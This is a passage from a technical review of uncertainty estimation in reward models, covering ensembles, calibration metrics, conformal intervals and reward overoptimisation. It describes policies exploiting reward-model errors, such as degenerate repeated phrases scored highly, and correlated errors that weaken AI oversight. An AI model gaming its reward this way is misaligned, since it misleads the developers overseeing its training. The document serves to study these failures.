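| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Average of five fine-tuning seeds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Average of five pretraining seeds | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

The pretraining ensemble did best with a small KL coefficient τ, but its result also fell eventually. Coste and colleagues (2023), who used simulated labels, had been more optimistic about ensembles.

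Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that training against the reward had exaggerated:

- Reddit summaries became about twice as long, and the longest stretch copied from the post also doubled. In the training data, annotators had preferred longer summaries and more copying only slightly.
- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors.
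- In conversation, about half of the answers became lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data.

The changes in length, the copying and the loss of numbers appeared with every member of the ensemble. Lists became this common with only three of the five members, but they also did with the ensemble's average score. Eisenstein and colleagues describe all of these as cases where the members agree. For lists, however, the members probably disagreed, and averaging their scores hid this.

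The reward models in an ensemble can share an error about length because they extrapolate the same weak pattern. Suppose five models add 0.18, 0.19, 0.20, 0.21 and 0.22 to the reward for each extra sentence. For an answer with 20 extra sentences, they add 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.32. If readers would actually lower the score of such an answer by 2, the ensemble's average is 6 too high, which is 19 of its own standard deviations.

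### Reward models from different developers

T5 models are small and old, and the copies differed only in their seeds. Later researchers compared reward models with different origins, which should have less in common. Afrin and Shihab calculated how many independent evaluators a panel is worth. If K evaluators' errors are equally large and have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

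$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

The researchers' panel of four reward models was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an error correlation of 0.56. The real correlation is probably lower. The researchers didn't know the true quality of the answers, so they measured errors against another learned evaluator, whose own mistakes then looked like an error that all four models shared. If those mistakes made up 30% of the measured error variance, the real correlation would be 0.37 and the panel would be equivalent to about 1.9 independent models.

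They avoided this difficulty with school maths problems, where a program can check the answers. For each of 120 problems, five evaluators chose from 32 answers written by a small language model. Single evaluators chose a correct answer 7.2% of the time on average, and averaging all five evaluators' scores raised this to 10.0%. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 37% of the problems, so averaging still led to a wrong choice on most of the problems that had a correct answer available. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement did no better than the plain average, within the margin of error.

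*OSReward* (2026) compared 27 AI judges of whether a computer-use agent had completed its task. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.731 for judges from the same model family and 0.709 for judges from different families. Judges could agree this much without sharing errors. If half the tasks were successes, two judges that were each right 92% of the time and made independent mistakes would have a kappa of about 0.71. But the small difference between same-family and cross-family agreement suggests that choosing judges from several families adds little diversity.

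*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The study covers language models in general, so it is only indirect evidence about reward models, but developers build reward models from these language models.

Reward models in an ensemble can share some biases and differ on others. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them close to the state of the art. All five preferred a confident wrong answer to the same wrong answer with an expression of doubt. When the correct answer included such an expression, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The models differed on length. An older model favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones penalised them, probably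 because their developers had tried to remove the earlier bias. An ensemble of these five would disagree about wordy answers, which is a useful warning, but all its members would reward false confidence.

### Why disagreement can vanish without new knowledge

Members can also agree when none of them has learned the answer. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a two-region problem. A hidden bit J is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training data come from the first region, where the labels are coin flips regardless of J. The query comes from the second region, where the label equals J 90% of the time.

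No amount of data from the first region provides any information about J. A correct posterior therefore stays evenly divided between a 90% and a 10% chance that the query's label is 1. The average prediction is 50%, and the epistemic uncertainty is

$$\log 2 - h(0.1) = 0.368 \text{ nats}$$

where h(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. This is the same as the 0.53 bits in the first section's example of two members that predict 90% and 10%.

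Young trained eight small networks on a long series of such problems, each with a new J, new training data and a label for the query. Since J is unpredictable, a network does best by answering 50% every time, and all eight learned to do so. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true uncertainty stayed at 0.368. The networks would pass a calibration test, because the label is 1 half the time.

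The general theorem makes three assumptions:

1. One prediction rule is the best possible on average, and the networks can represent it.
2. Training leads to that rule from any random seed.
3. The measure of disagreement is bounded, changes continuously with the predictions and is zero when they are identical.

Disagreement then falls to zero for an ensemble of any size, however uncertain the query is. One label from the second region would reduce the true uncertainty from 0.368 to 0.146 nats, but there is no reason to request one when the ensemble fully agrees.

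A typical reward ensemble does not meet these conditions for unfamiliar answers, because it learns from one data set that has no labels for those answers. The theorem applies better to uncertainty about an individual user. Suppose half the annotators like jokes and half dislike them, and nothing in the prompt shows which kind of user is asking. Every member trained on the pooled votes learns that a joke is worth nothing, so the members agree on a value that is wrong for every user.

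Young's other theorem is closer to ordinary ensembles. It concerns linear models with more weights than data points, trained until they fit the data exactly. For example, suppose a learner in the garden finds out only that the path's reward is 1 higher than the lawn's. Each ensemble member starts with random rewards for the path and the lawn, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation α. Gradient descent adjusts the two rewards until the path's is 1 higher, but it leaves their sum at its random starting value because the sum doesn't affect the fit.

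The members' rewards for the lawn end up with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71α. The exact posterior from the section on priors, which used a prior standard deviation of 1, has the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.71. The ensemble is therefore right if α happens to be 1. At α = 0.1 it is ten times too certain, although it fits the data equally well. In general, for a query with features x,

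$$\text{ensemble variance} = \alpha^2\,\|P x\|^2, \qquad \text{posterior variance} = \sigma_0^2\,\|P x\|^2$$

where Px is the part of x in directions that the training data do not cover, and σ₀ is the prior standard deviation of each weight. In Young's test, with 60 weights and 20 data points, ensembles of 256 members matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

Disagreement thus depends on α, a training choice. But both formulas contain the same factor ‖Px‖², so under this prior the ensemble ranks queries correctly by uncertainty, which is enough for choosing queries but not for approving a policy.

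Reward models differ from this setting because they start from pretrained weights. Members that share a pretrained model start with the same values for almost every weight, which is like setting α to zero in most directions. This may be why varying the fine-tuning seed produced less disagreement than varying the pretraining seed in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Linear heads on a frozen network can end up identical, so that they never disagree. With 4,096 weights and 50,000 noisy comparisons, there will normally be a single best head, and heads trained to convergence on the same comparisons would all reach it.

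Model size might also reduce disagreement. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) starts from the fact that averages vary less than individual scores. If members' scores have a standard deviation of 1, the averages of separate groups of 16 members have a standard deviation of 0.25. Comparing the groups would therefore suggest much less uncertainty than comparing individual members, although no group has learned anything more. When Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into larger and larger groups, the groups disagreed less, and their disagreement became slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

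Kirsch then suggests that a wide network behaves like an ensemble internally because it averages over many units. Wider networks trained on handwritten digits disagreed less with one another, while their accuracy stayed about the same. He also extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one, and they disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained wide networks. Kirsch acknowledges that other mechanisms could explain these results, and he did not test reward models. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, reward models from the same pretraining run agreed on the best summary less often as they grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

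### When members seem to disagree but don't

An ensemble can also greatly overestimate uncertainty. Its members can agree on a preference but set the reward's zero point differently, as in the first section's example. If one member scores two answers at 1 and 0, and another scores them at 11 and 10, both prefer the first by one point, but the standard deviation of each answer's score is 7.1. It is 5 with Zhai and colleagues' formula, which divides by the number of members rather than by that number minus one.

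Some ways of combining scores are meaningless when the ensemble's members have different zero points. If a developer takes the minimum score, for instance, the member with the lowest zero point can determine every comparison for that reason alone.

A penalty on variance can also go wrong because adding a constant to all of one member's scores changes the variance but none of that member's predictions. Suppose two members score answer A at 1 and 2, and both score answer B at 0. The variance is 0.5 for A and 0 for B, so the penalty should count slightly against A. Adding 10 to the second member's scores raises the variances to 60.5 and 50. The gap between them is now 10.5 instead of 0.5, so the penalty counts against A 21 times as much as it should. Adding 10 to the first member's scores instead gives variances of 40.5 and 50, and the penalty counts against B, the answer on which the members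 originally agreed.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the zero point during training by adding a small penalty to each member's loss:

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2$$

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and η is 0.01 in their experiments. The penalty is zero when the two scores add up to zero. Both members in the example above can therefore shift their scores to 0.5 and −0.5 without changing their predictions, which removes the false disagreement.

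A developer can centre a trained ensemble's scores by subtracting each member's average over a fixed set of answers to the same prompt. This has to be done separately for each prompt. If one member scores 10 too high on half the prompts and another scores 10 too high on the other half, their overall averages are equal, so standardising over the whole data set doesn't remove the disagreement. Centring by prompt also removes any information about whether one prompt's answers are better overall than another's. The comparisons never contained that information, but a system that uses the same reward threshold for every prompt would need it.

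### Making members more diverse

Zhai and colleagues tried to make five LoRA adapters differ by stacking their A matrices and adding a loss term that favours a large nuclear norm, the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values. For a given overall size of the weights, this sum is larger when the rows point in many different directions.

| Reward model | Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
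| OPT, 330 million parameters | Single model | 69.4% | 0.485 |
| OPT, 330 million parameters | Five adapters | 69.7% | 0.480 |
| OPT, 330 million parameters | Five adapters, diversity term | 69.7% | 0.481 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Single model | 68.5% | 0.515 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Five adapters | 71.0% | 0.496 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Five adapters, diversity term | 72.0% | 0.485 |

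The diversity term barely changed the expected calibration error (ECE), and the ECE values are suspicious. With an accuracy of 72%, a model that was 50% confident in every choice would have an ECE of 0.22, and one that was always certain would have 0.28. The paper sorts pairs into bins by their difference in reward. If that difference is the preferred answer's reward minus the rejected one's, nearly every bin contains only correct rankings or only wrong ones, and the reported ECE does not measure calibration.

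The ECE also tests the ensemble's average prediction, not whether its members disagree by the right amount. Zhai and colleagues' more relevant evidence is how the standard deviation changed as a policy moved away from its starting model. The diverse ensemble's standard deviation rose steadily, while the ordinary ensemble's rose quickly at first and then stopped distinguishing good answers from over-optimised ones.

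Their training method makes this standard deviation hard to interpret, because the loss depends only on the members' average reward. If one member prefers answer X by 3 and another prefers answer Y by 1, the loss is the same as if both preferred X by 1. So members can disagree even about comparisons in the training data, where disagreement isn't a sign of missing data. Members with different A matrices can also give the same scores.

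Another approach is to draw each member's starting weights from the prior and keep its weights close to them, for example by penalising changes. In a related method, randomised priors, each member is the sum of a trained network and a fixed random one. The random networks should keep the members' predictions different where there are no data. Young notes earlier findings that such ensembles can behave like samples from a posterior. In the garden example, this amounts to setting α equal to the prior standard deviation, which the designer still has to choose. It is also unclear what random starting point would suit a reward model whose useful knowledge comes from a single pretrained network. Young tested neither method on reward models.

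Using different base models adds diversity that fine-tuning does not easily remove. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on two base models, Llama and Gemma, with the same comparisons and settings. They had the reward models score every word in the vocabulary as a one-word answer to what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama model ranked words about achievement and freedom higher than the Gemma model did, and the Gemma model ranked words about love and friendship higher. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. It closed with about 100,000 comparisons, but a gap with a third base model, Qwen, remained.

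Changing the source of the comparisons made little difference to this gap, so an ensemble that varied only its preference data would probably have missed it. But Christian and colleagues report that in an earlier study of ten leading reward models, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the variance in how differently the models ranked words.

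*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) found the opposite pattern for a different bias. It put short phrases mentioning a race or gender before otherwise identical answers. The base models started with different preferences between these phrases, but after training on comparisons, all the reward models favoured the same ones. The two studies are compatible if ensemble members learn the same things from the comparisons and keep their original differences where the comparisons contain little information. In that case, using several base models can reveal gaps in the data, but not biases that the members learn from the data.

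To detect those biases, developers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the same comparisons. Afrin and Shihab propose using two such measures with unrelated mistakes to estimate the variance of an ensemble's error. Suitable measures are hard to find for open-ended prompts. The two held-out evaluators they tried ranked answers in partly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.21. On maths problems, where a program could check the answers, they had 80 pairs of answers. The estimated variance was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the resulting guarantee was too loose to be useful. They calculate that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs.

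## Are reward models calibrated on new data?

Disagreement between reward models does not reveal an error they all share, but a developer can check for one by comparing their predictions and stated uncertainty with labels from outside the training data. In the tests in this section, the models scored a fixed set of answers, with no policy searching for high scores, so the tests are easier than real training.

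### Good predictions, weak uncertainty

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained ensembles on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Each member started from the same pretrained language model with its own random final layer, and was trained on a random half of the comparisons. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated on new Reddit posts and on news articles, which were absent from the training data. The news articles were a mild test, though, because the largest models agreed with annotators about as often on news comparisons (66%) as on Reddit ones (65%).

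Gleave and Irving tested whether the members of an ensemble disagree more when its predictions are less accurate. They needed to know the true choice probabilities, so they trained one reward model on all the data, treated its predictions as the truth, and drew artificial labels from them. They then trained ensembles on some of these labels and measured how far each prediction was from the truth. The rank correlation between this error and the ensemble's variance was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, the highest they found. In a separate test with real labels, choosing 4,096 training comparisons by highest ensemble variance was no better than choosing them at random.

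Even a perfect posterior would not give a correlation of 1 between uncertainty and error, because high uncertainty only makes a large error more likely. If the correct standard deviation were 1 for half the comparisons and 2 for the other half, its rank correlation with the size of the error would be only 0.35. Gleave and Irving's correlation of 0.36 could therefore mean that the variances were bad, or that the true uncertainty hardly differed between summaries. Either would explain why active learning failed. The correlation also can't show whether the posterior is too wide or too narrow, since multiplying every variance by ten would leave it unchanged.

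### Four methods compared

*RewardUQ* is the broadest comparison so far. It covers four ways of attaching an interval to a reward model's score.

| Method | Source of the uncertainty |
|---|---|
| MLP-head ensemble | Disagreement between 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model |
| LoRA ensemble | Disagreement between 8 sets of adapters |
| Dropout | Changes in the score when 20 random masks each switch off part of the network's last layer |
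| Bayesian linear head | A posterior over the weights of a single linear layer on a frozen language model |

The dropout method trains a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its reward for an answer is τ log(π/π₀), where π is the trained model's probability for that answer and π₀ is the starting model's.

The researchers trained each method on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 comparisons labeled by an AI model, and on two other data sets. They then tested the methods on RewardBench, which has chat, safety and reasoning questions. In a closer analysis of two models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, all four methods had an ECE below 0.1. The researchers had selected settings with an ECE below 0.05 on held-out UltraFeedback data, so calibration may have worsened somewhat on the new data.

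No method was always best. The starting model mattered more than the method, especially for the two methods that keep the language model frozen. These did much better when the language model had already been trained as a reward model, on 26 million comparisons. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Its calibration plots complicate this explanation, because the smaller model was also slightly overconfident on the few comparisons it predicted confidently.

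### Intervals that pass without being right

*RewardUQ* also scores the intervals. It turns them into an upper and a lower bound on the probability that people prefer an answer, sorts the upper bounds into bins, and computes

$$\mathrm{EBCE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\max\big(\text{observed frequency}_m - \text{mean upper bound}_m,\ 0\big)$$

This expected bound calibration error (EBCE) was below 0.01 for the two models above. In the full results it was typically below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the MLP-head ensemble on a 32-billion-parameter model.

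Only bounds on the wrong side of the observed frequency count as errors, so an upper bound of 100% for every comparison gives a perfect score. The three-member ensemble from the first section shows how this can happen. Every member scores one answer 1 point above the other, which predicts a 73% chance that it is preferred, but each answer's scores have a standard deviation of 3. *RewardUQ* sets the upper bound by subtracting the lowest plausible reward of one answer from the highest plausible reward of the other. With intervals of two standard deviations, the bounds run from almost 0% to almost 100%. The penalty that pulls scores towards zero should prevent this, but the search for the best settings turned it off for three of the ten starting models.

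A model can also get a low EBCE with zero-width intervals. The evaluation counts every comparison in both orders, so each bin with a frequency above the prediction has a matching bin with a frequency below the prediction by the same amount. EBCE counts only the bins where the frequency is above the prediction, so with zero-width intervals it is exactly half the ECE. A model with an ECE of 0.02 would have an EBCE of 0.01 without expressing any uncertainty about its rewards.

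Averaging within bins hides further errors. Suppose 100 comparisons have an upper bound of 80%, and the true probability is 95% for half of them and 55% for the rest. The average is 75%, which is below the bound, so the EBCE is zero even though the bound is too low for half the comparisons.

The researchers used a second score to choose between settings that passed limits on ECE and EBCE. It calls a prediction confident if the two answers' reward intervals do not overlap. If T and F are the shares of right and wrong predictions, and C_T and C_F are the shares that are right and confident or wrong and confident, the score is

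$$\frac{C_T}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{C_F}{F + 0.2T}$$

Very wide intervals always overlap and score 0, which makes up for one weakness of EBCE. But the score can be higher for intervals that are too narrow. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time and has no uncertainty is confident about everything and scores 0.62. Another model with the same accuracy is confident in 60% of its right predictions and only 20% of its wrong ones. It scores only 0.52, even though its confidence helps distinguish right predictions from wrong ones.

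*RewardUQ* is better evidence about predicted choices than about the width of reward intervals. None of its scores measures how often its intervals contain the true reward, and the intervals have no stated probability of containing it.

### The Laplace approximation

The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings. Its posterior comes from the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable weights and centers a normal distribution on them. This works because the logarithm of the posterior is roughly a downward parabola near its peak, and the exponential of such a parabola has the shape of a normal distribution. The more sharply the parabola curves, the narrower the distribution is.

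Let z be the list of numbers that the language model computes for an answer, and let d be the difference between these lists for the two answers in a comparison. For a normal prior with variance 1/λ on each weight, the curvature matrix and the variance of an answer's reward are

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^{\top}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[r] = z^{\top}H^{-1}z$$

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of the recorded choice. The factor p(1 − p) is small for near-certain choices, because these carry little information about the size of the reward.

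*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies this to a final layer with about 512 weights. This makes H small enough to compute exactly, but ignores uncertainty in the rest of the network. Cercola et al. describe the resulting uncertainty as calibrated. They use it to choose which comparisons to request, which only requires it to rank the comparisons correctly.

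*RewardUQ* leaves out the factor p(1 − p) to save computation. Suppose the data consist of 100 comparisons of the same two answers, which differ by 1 in a single feature, and people choose the better answer 88 times. With a weak prior, the standard deviation of the reward gap should be 1/√(100 × 0.88 × 0.12) = 0.31, but without the factor it is 0.10. *RewardUQ* sets the interval at ±0.05, half of this smaller standard deviation, which would contain the true gap about 13% of the time.

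Because p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, leaving it out at least halves the standard deviation wherever the data outweigh the prior. The intervals there would contain the true reward at most 20% of the time, even if every other assumption were correct. The head may rank high partly because the ranking score does little to penalize narrow intervals.

### A case where the truth is measurable

Process reward models score each step of a solution, usually in mathematics. Users often read the score as the probability that a language model will reach the right answer if it continues from that step. This probability can be measured, unlike a person's reward function. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) measured it by having language models continue from each step eight times and counting the correct answers.

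The leading process reward model tested was too optimistic. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, its expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.10 to 0.28, depending on which language model was solving them. On the harder AIME competition problems from 2024 and 2025, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.51, and overestimates accounted for more than 96% of the squared error. This is partly because the reward model doesn't have information about which language model will finish the solution, so it gives the same score whether that model is strong or weak.

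Park and colleagues retrained the reward model on solutions to 500 other problems from the same source as MATH500. They had it predict several quantiles of the success rate instead of one number. On MATH500 this lowered the ECE to between 0.09 and 0.15. The improvement on AIME looks much larger:

| Language model | Success rate on AIME, one attempt | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 0.236 | 0.004 |
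| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 9.3% | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.9% | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 7.8% | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 14.1% | 0.508 | 0.069 |

But a reward model that always predicted failure would have an ECE roughly equal to the success rate, and retraining clearly beat that baseline only for R1-Qwen-7B. The retrained model improved by learning to be pessimistic about hard problems, but its ECE is weak evidence that it could tell promising solutions from hopeless ones. Park and colleagues warn that ECE can reward constant predictions. Young's networks similarly passed a calibration test by always answering 50%.

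The errors mattered when a system used the scores to decide how many solutions to attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, getting at least one correct answer with 99% probability takes log(0.01)/log(1 − p) attempts, which is 2 if p is 90% and 21 if p is 20%. With the original scores, the system stopped after about one attempt per MATH500 problem, and Llama-3.2-1B solved 23% of the problems. With the retrained model's 10% quantile as a cautious estimate of p, Llama made about 41 attempts per problem and solved 46%, close to the 48% it solved with a fixed 64 attempts.

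### Recalibration

Temperature scaling, the usual way to correct predicted probabilities, takes much less compute than retraining. It divides the difference in reward by a constant T before applying the logistic function, and chooses T to fit held-out labels. If predictions of 90% come true 80% of the time, a T of 1.6 corrects them. More flexible methods, such as isotonic regression, fit a rising curve from predicted to observed frequencies.

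Temperature scaling has the same effect as changing β, so a temperature T fitted to one group of annotators can be wrong for another. Suppose a developer fits T to careful annotators, who choose the better of two answers 88% of the time. If new annotators have half the β, they will choose it 73% of the time, and the prediction will be 15 percentage points too high. Temperature scaling also leaves the posterior over rewards unchanged, as does the Platt scaling in the *Alignment Auditor*.

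Park and colleagues found that temperature scaling, isotonic regression and a similar binning method worked for some weak language models, whose success the reward model consistently overestimated. The three methods typically failed on AIME. They correct every answer with a given score by the same amount, but a score of 80% may be nearly right on an easy problem and far too high on a hard one.

There is little evidence on whether recalibrated preference reward models stay calibrated on new data, so the best guide comes from image classifiers. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that several recent classifiers were underconfident on familiar images. Temperature scaling, a recalibration method, lowered one model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.094 to 0.016, but on badly corrupted images it raised another model's ECE by up to 0.034. This can happen if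 recalibration raises a classifier's confidence from 70% to 80% to match its accuracy on familiar images, and corruption then lowers that accuracy to 70%. The recalibrated classifier is overconfident on the corrupted images, where its original 70% would have been correct.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 classifiers and tested them under realistic changes in the data, such as images from new hospital scanners. Models that started from large pretrained networks stayed better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and averaging the predictions of an ensemble improved calibration further. Both findings are encouraging, since reward models also start from pretrained networks. But they concern the average prediction, so they don't show that members of a reward ensemble disagree by the right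 amount.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction gives an interval that is guaranteed to contain the true rating with a chosen probability, which is a stronger result than a corrected probability. Suppose a developer has 99 answers with numerical ratings that were not used in training. The developer sorts the reward model's errors on them by size and finds that the 90th smallest is 1.64. For a new answer, the interval is the predicted rating plus or minus 1.64. If the new answer comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so the interval contains its rating with at least 90% probability. This holds however bad the reward model is, but a worse model gets wider intervals.

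The guarantee holds only on average over answers, so coverage could be 95% on ordinary prompts and 45% on the most unusual tenth, and still average 90%. It also applies to the rating an annotator gives, so if annotators share a bias, the interval covers the biased rating.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapt the interval's width to each answer. Their reward model predicts many quantiles of the rating, and they use the held-out data to determine how many neighbouring quantiles an interval must span. They prove that the intervals contain the rating at the intended rate on average and, under stronger assumptions, that coverage approaches that rate for nearly every individual answer as the held-out data grow.

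Both proofs assume that new answers come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. But Pan and colleagues want intervals because a policy in training produces answers unlike those in the data, and they apply the intervals to those answers. Suppose the errors in the example above are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model overrates a new kind of answer by 2 on average. The 90% intervals would then contain the true rating 36% of the time. A developer could give more weight to held-out answers that resemble the new ones, but this requires enough similar answers, and it fails if people's standards have also changed. The coverage guarantee that Park and colleagues prove for their quantiles rests on the same assumption, so it does not extend from MATH problems to AIME.

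A method can still work when a change in the data voids its guarantee, but only a test on the new data can show this. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that such changes void its guarantee and tests its method under them. When the language changed between calibration and testing, its method for estimating a language model's confidence had an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's raw probabilities. Few comparable tests exist for rewards, partly because, as *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) notes, researchers rarely use conformal methods in preference learning.

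### New languages, annotators and styles

Most tests of reward models in other languages measure accuracy. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025), a reward derived from an English-trained model picked the preferred answer in 71% of English pairs, 62% of Russian pairs and 61% of Spanish pairs. If its predictions were calibrated in English and equally confident in Spanish, the Spanish predictions would be overconfident by 10 percentage points. Checking this would require measuring confidence too.

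Scores can also differ between languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) tested four reward models and four language models acting as judges on the same questions and answers in 23 languages, and found a bias toward higher scores in lower-resource languages. If the bias adds the same amount to every answer to a prompt, it affects only systems that use one score threshold for all prompts. Even within English, the relation between an answer's score and its rank can vary from prompt to prompt, as *InfAlign* (2024) found when it scored 100 answers to each of ten prompts.

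Changes in what people want are harder to test, because the right answer changes too. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, built a reward model that reads example comparisons along with the prompt and adapts to them without retraining. They varied the share of reversed examples from 0% to 100% and measured how often the model followed the reversed preference on new moral dilemmas. The average gap between the two proportions, which they call ECE, fell from 0.099 with 8 examples to 0.076 with 64.

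This measure differs from the usual ECE. If 30% of the examples are reversed, a calibrated model could give the usual preference a probability of 70% on every dilemma, and would then choose the usual answer every time. A perfect score on the test requires choosing the reversed answer 30% of the time. Across the eleven mixtures, this perfectly calibrated model would score 0.18, which is worse than the real model.

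The model also outputs a distribution over the probability that people prefer an answer, but the training objective largely fixes its width. Hong, Tang and Wang prove that the optimal width for a pair under this objective depends only on the prior and the weight of a penalty for departing from it. With 8 examples and their chosen setting, the optimal distribution is as narrow as if it were based on 80 votes on that pair, whether or not the pair is familiar. AVRIL had a similar fault: its variance depended on a setting instead of the data.

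The evidence on changes in style is also about accuracy. Fein and colleagues' result on expressions of doubt does not show whether the reward models were at least less confident on those answers.

None of these studies measures the coverage of reward intervals in a new language, for annotators from a culture missing from the training data, or on long conversations and records of an AI agent's work. *mR3* (2025) describes research on multilingual reward models of any kind as highly limited. Researchers could partly fill two of these gaps with existing data. Professional translators have put RewardBench into 22 other languages, and *RewardUQ*'s code is public, so researchers could check the predictions of all four of its methods in those languages without collecting new labels. They could also train on annotators from some of the 75 countries in PRISM and test on annotators from the others.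 Both tests would show whether a reward model becomes less certain when it becomes less accurate, though neither would measure the coverage of reward intervals.

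## Does the uncertainty survive optimisation against the reward?

The tests in the last section used fixed sets of answers, but developers use reward models to search for answers that score highly. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a search selects for both. The answers it finds are therefore more overrated than ordinary answers, even if the reward model's errors average zero.

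### The optimiser's curse

In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this effect in business decisions. Suppose 100 options have normally distributed true values with mean 0 and variance 1, and each option's score adds an independent error with the same distribution. The highest score is 3.5 on average. Errors account for half the variance of the scores, so they also account for half of that 3.5, and the option's true value is only 1.8 on average.

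Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the scores with Bayes' rule. For a prior with mean 0 and variance s², and an error variance of 1, the posterior mean is

$$\text{posterior mean} = \frac{s^2}{s^2+1} \times \text{score}$$

With the correct s² of 1, the learner halves every score and predicts 1.8 for the highest-scoring option, which is right on average. Its 90% intervals also contain that option's true value 90% of the time. The choice depends only on the scores, all of which the posterior already takes into account, so knowing which option was chosen adds no information.

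A learner that assumes a prior variance of 4 multiplies each score by 0.8 instead and predicts 2.8. Its intervals are too wide for most options, so it would pass a test on randomly chosen ones:

| Option | Predicted value | True value | Coverage of the learner's 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0 | 0 | 93% |
| Best-looking of 100 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 71% |
| Best-looking of 10,000 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 41% |

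A correct posterior is therefore safe from selection on average, while a wrong one gets worse as the search gets longer.

In this example, a longer search still finds better options. In other cases, it can lower true quality if the largest errors are on bad answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 repeats a phrase that the reward model scores at 10, although people would score it at −5. The reward model scores all other answers correctly, and their values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best-scoring of 10 answers has an average score of 1.6 and an average true value of 1.5. The best-scoring of 1,000 has an average score of 7.5 and an average true value of −2.0, because the search finds the repeated phrase 63% of the time. A calibration test on a few hundred random answers would probably not include the phrase.

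*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) reports that an overtrained language model, when asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, kept repeating phrases such as "ensure quality". The reward model scored the answer at 7.1, while a larger one scored it at −0.9. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists the way optimisation amplifies such errors among the field's most important open problems.

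### Testing with a proxy and a gold model

Measuring this effect with people would require new human judgements at every stage of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled comparisons, a smaller proxy model was trained on those labels, and a policy was optimised against the proxy while the gold model measured the quality of the policy's outputs. The gold score eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising. Larger proxies and more data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

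Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles with this set-up in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The five members of each ensemble learned from the same 46,000 prompts and differed only in their random seeds. In half the experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

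In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, all three rules beat a single reward model. The final gold score was about 30% higher with clean labels and up to 75% higher with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell under the mean but not under the other two rules.

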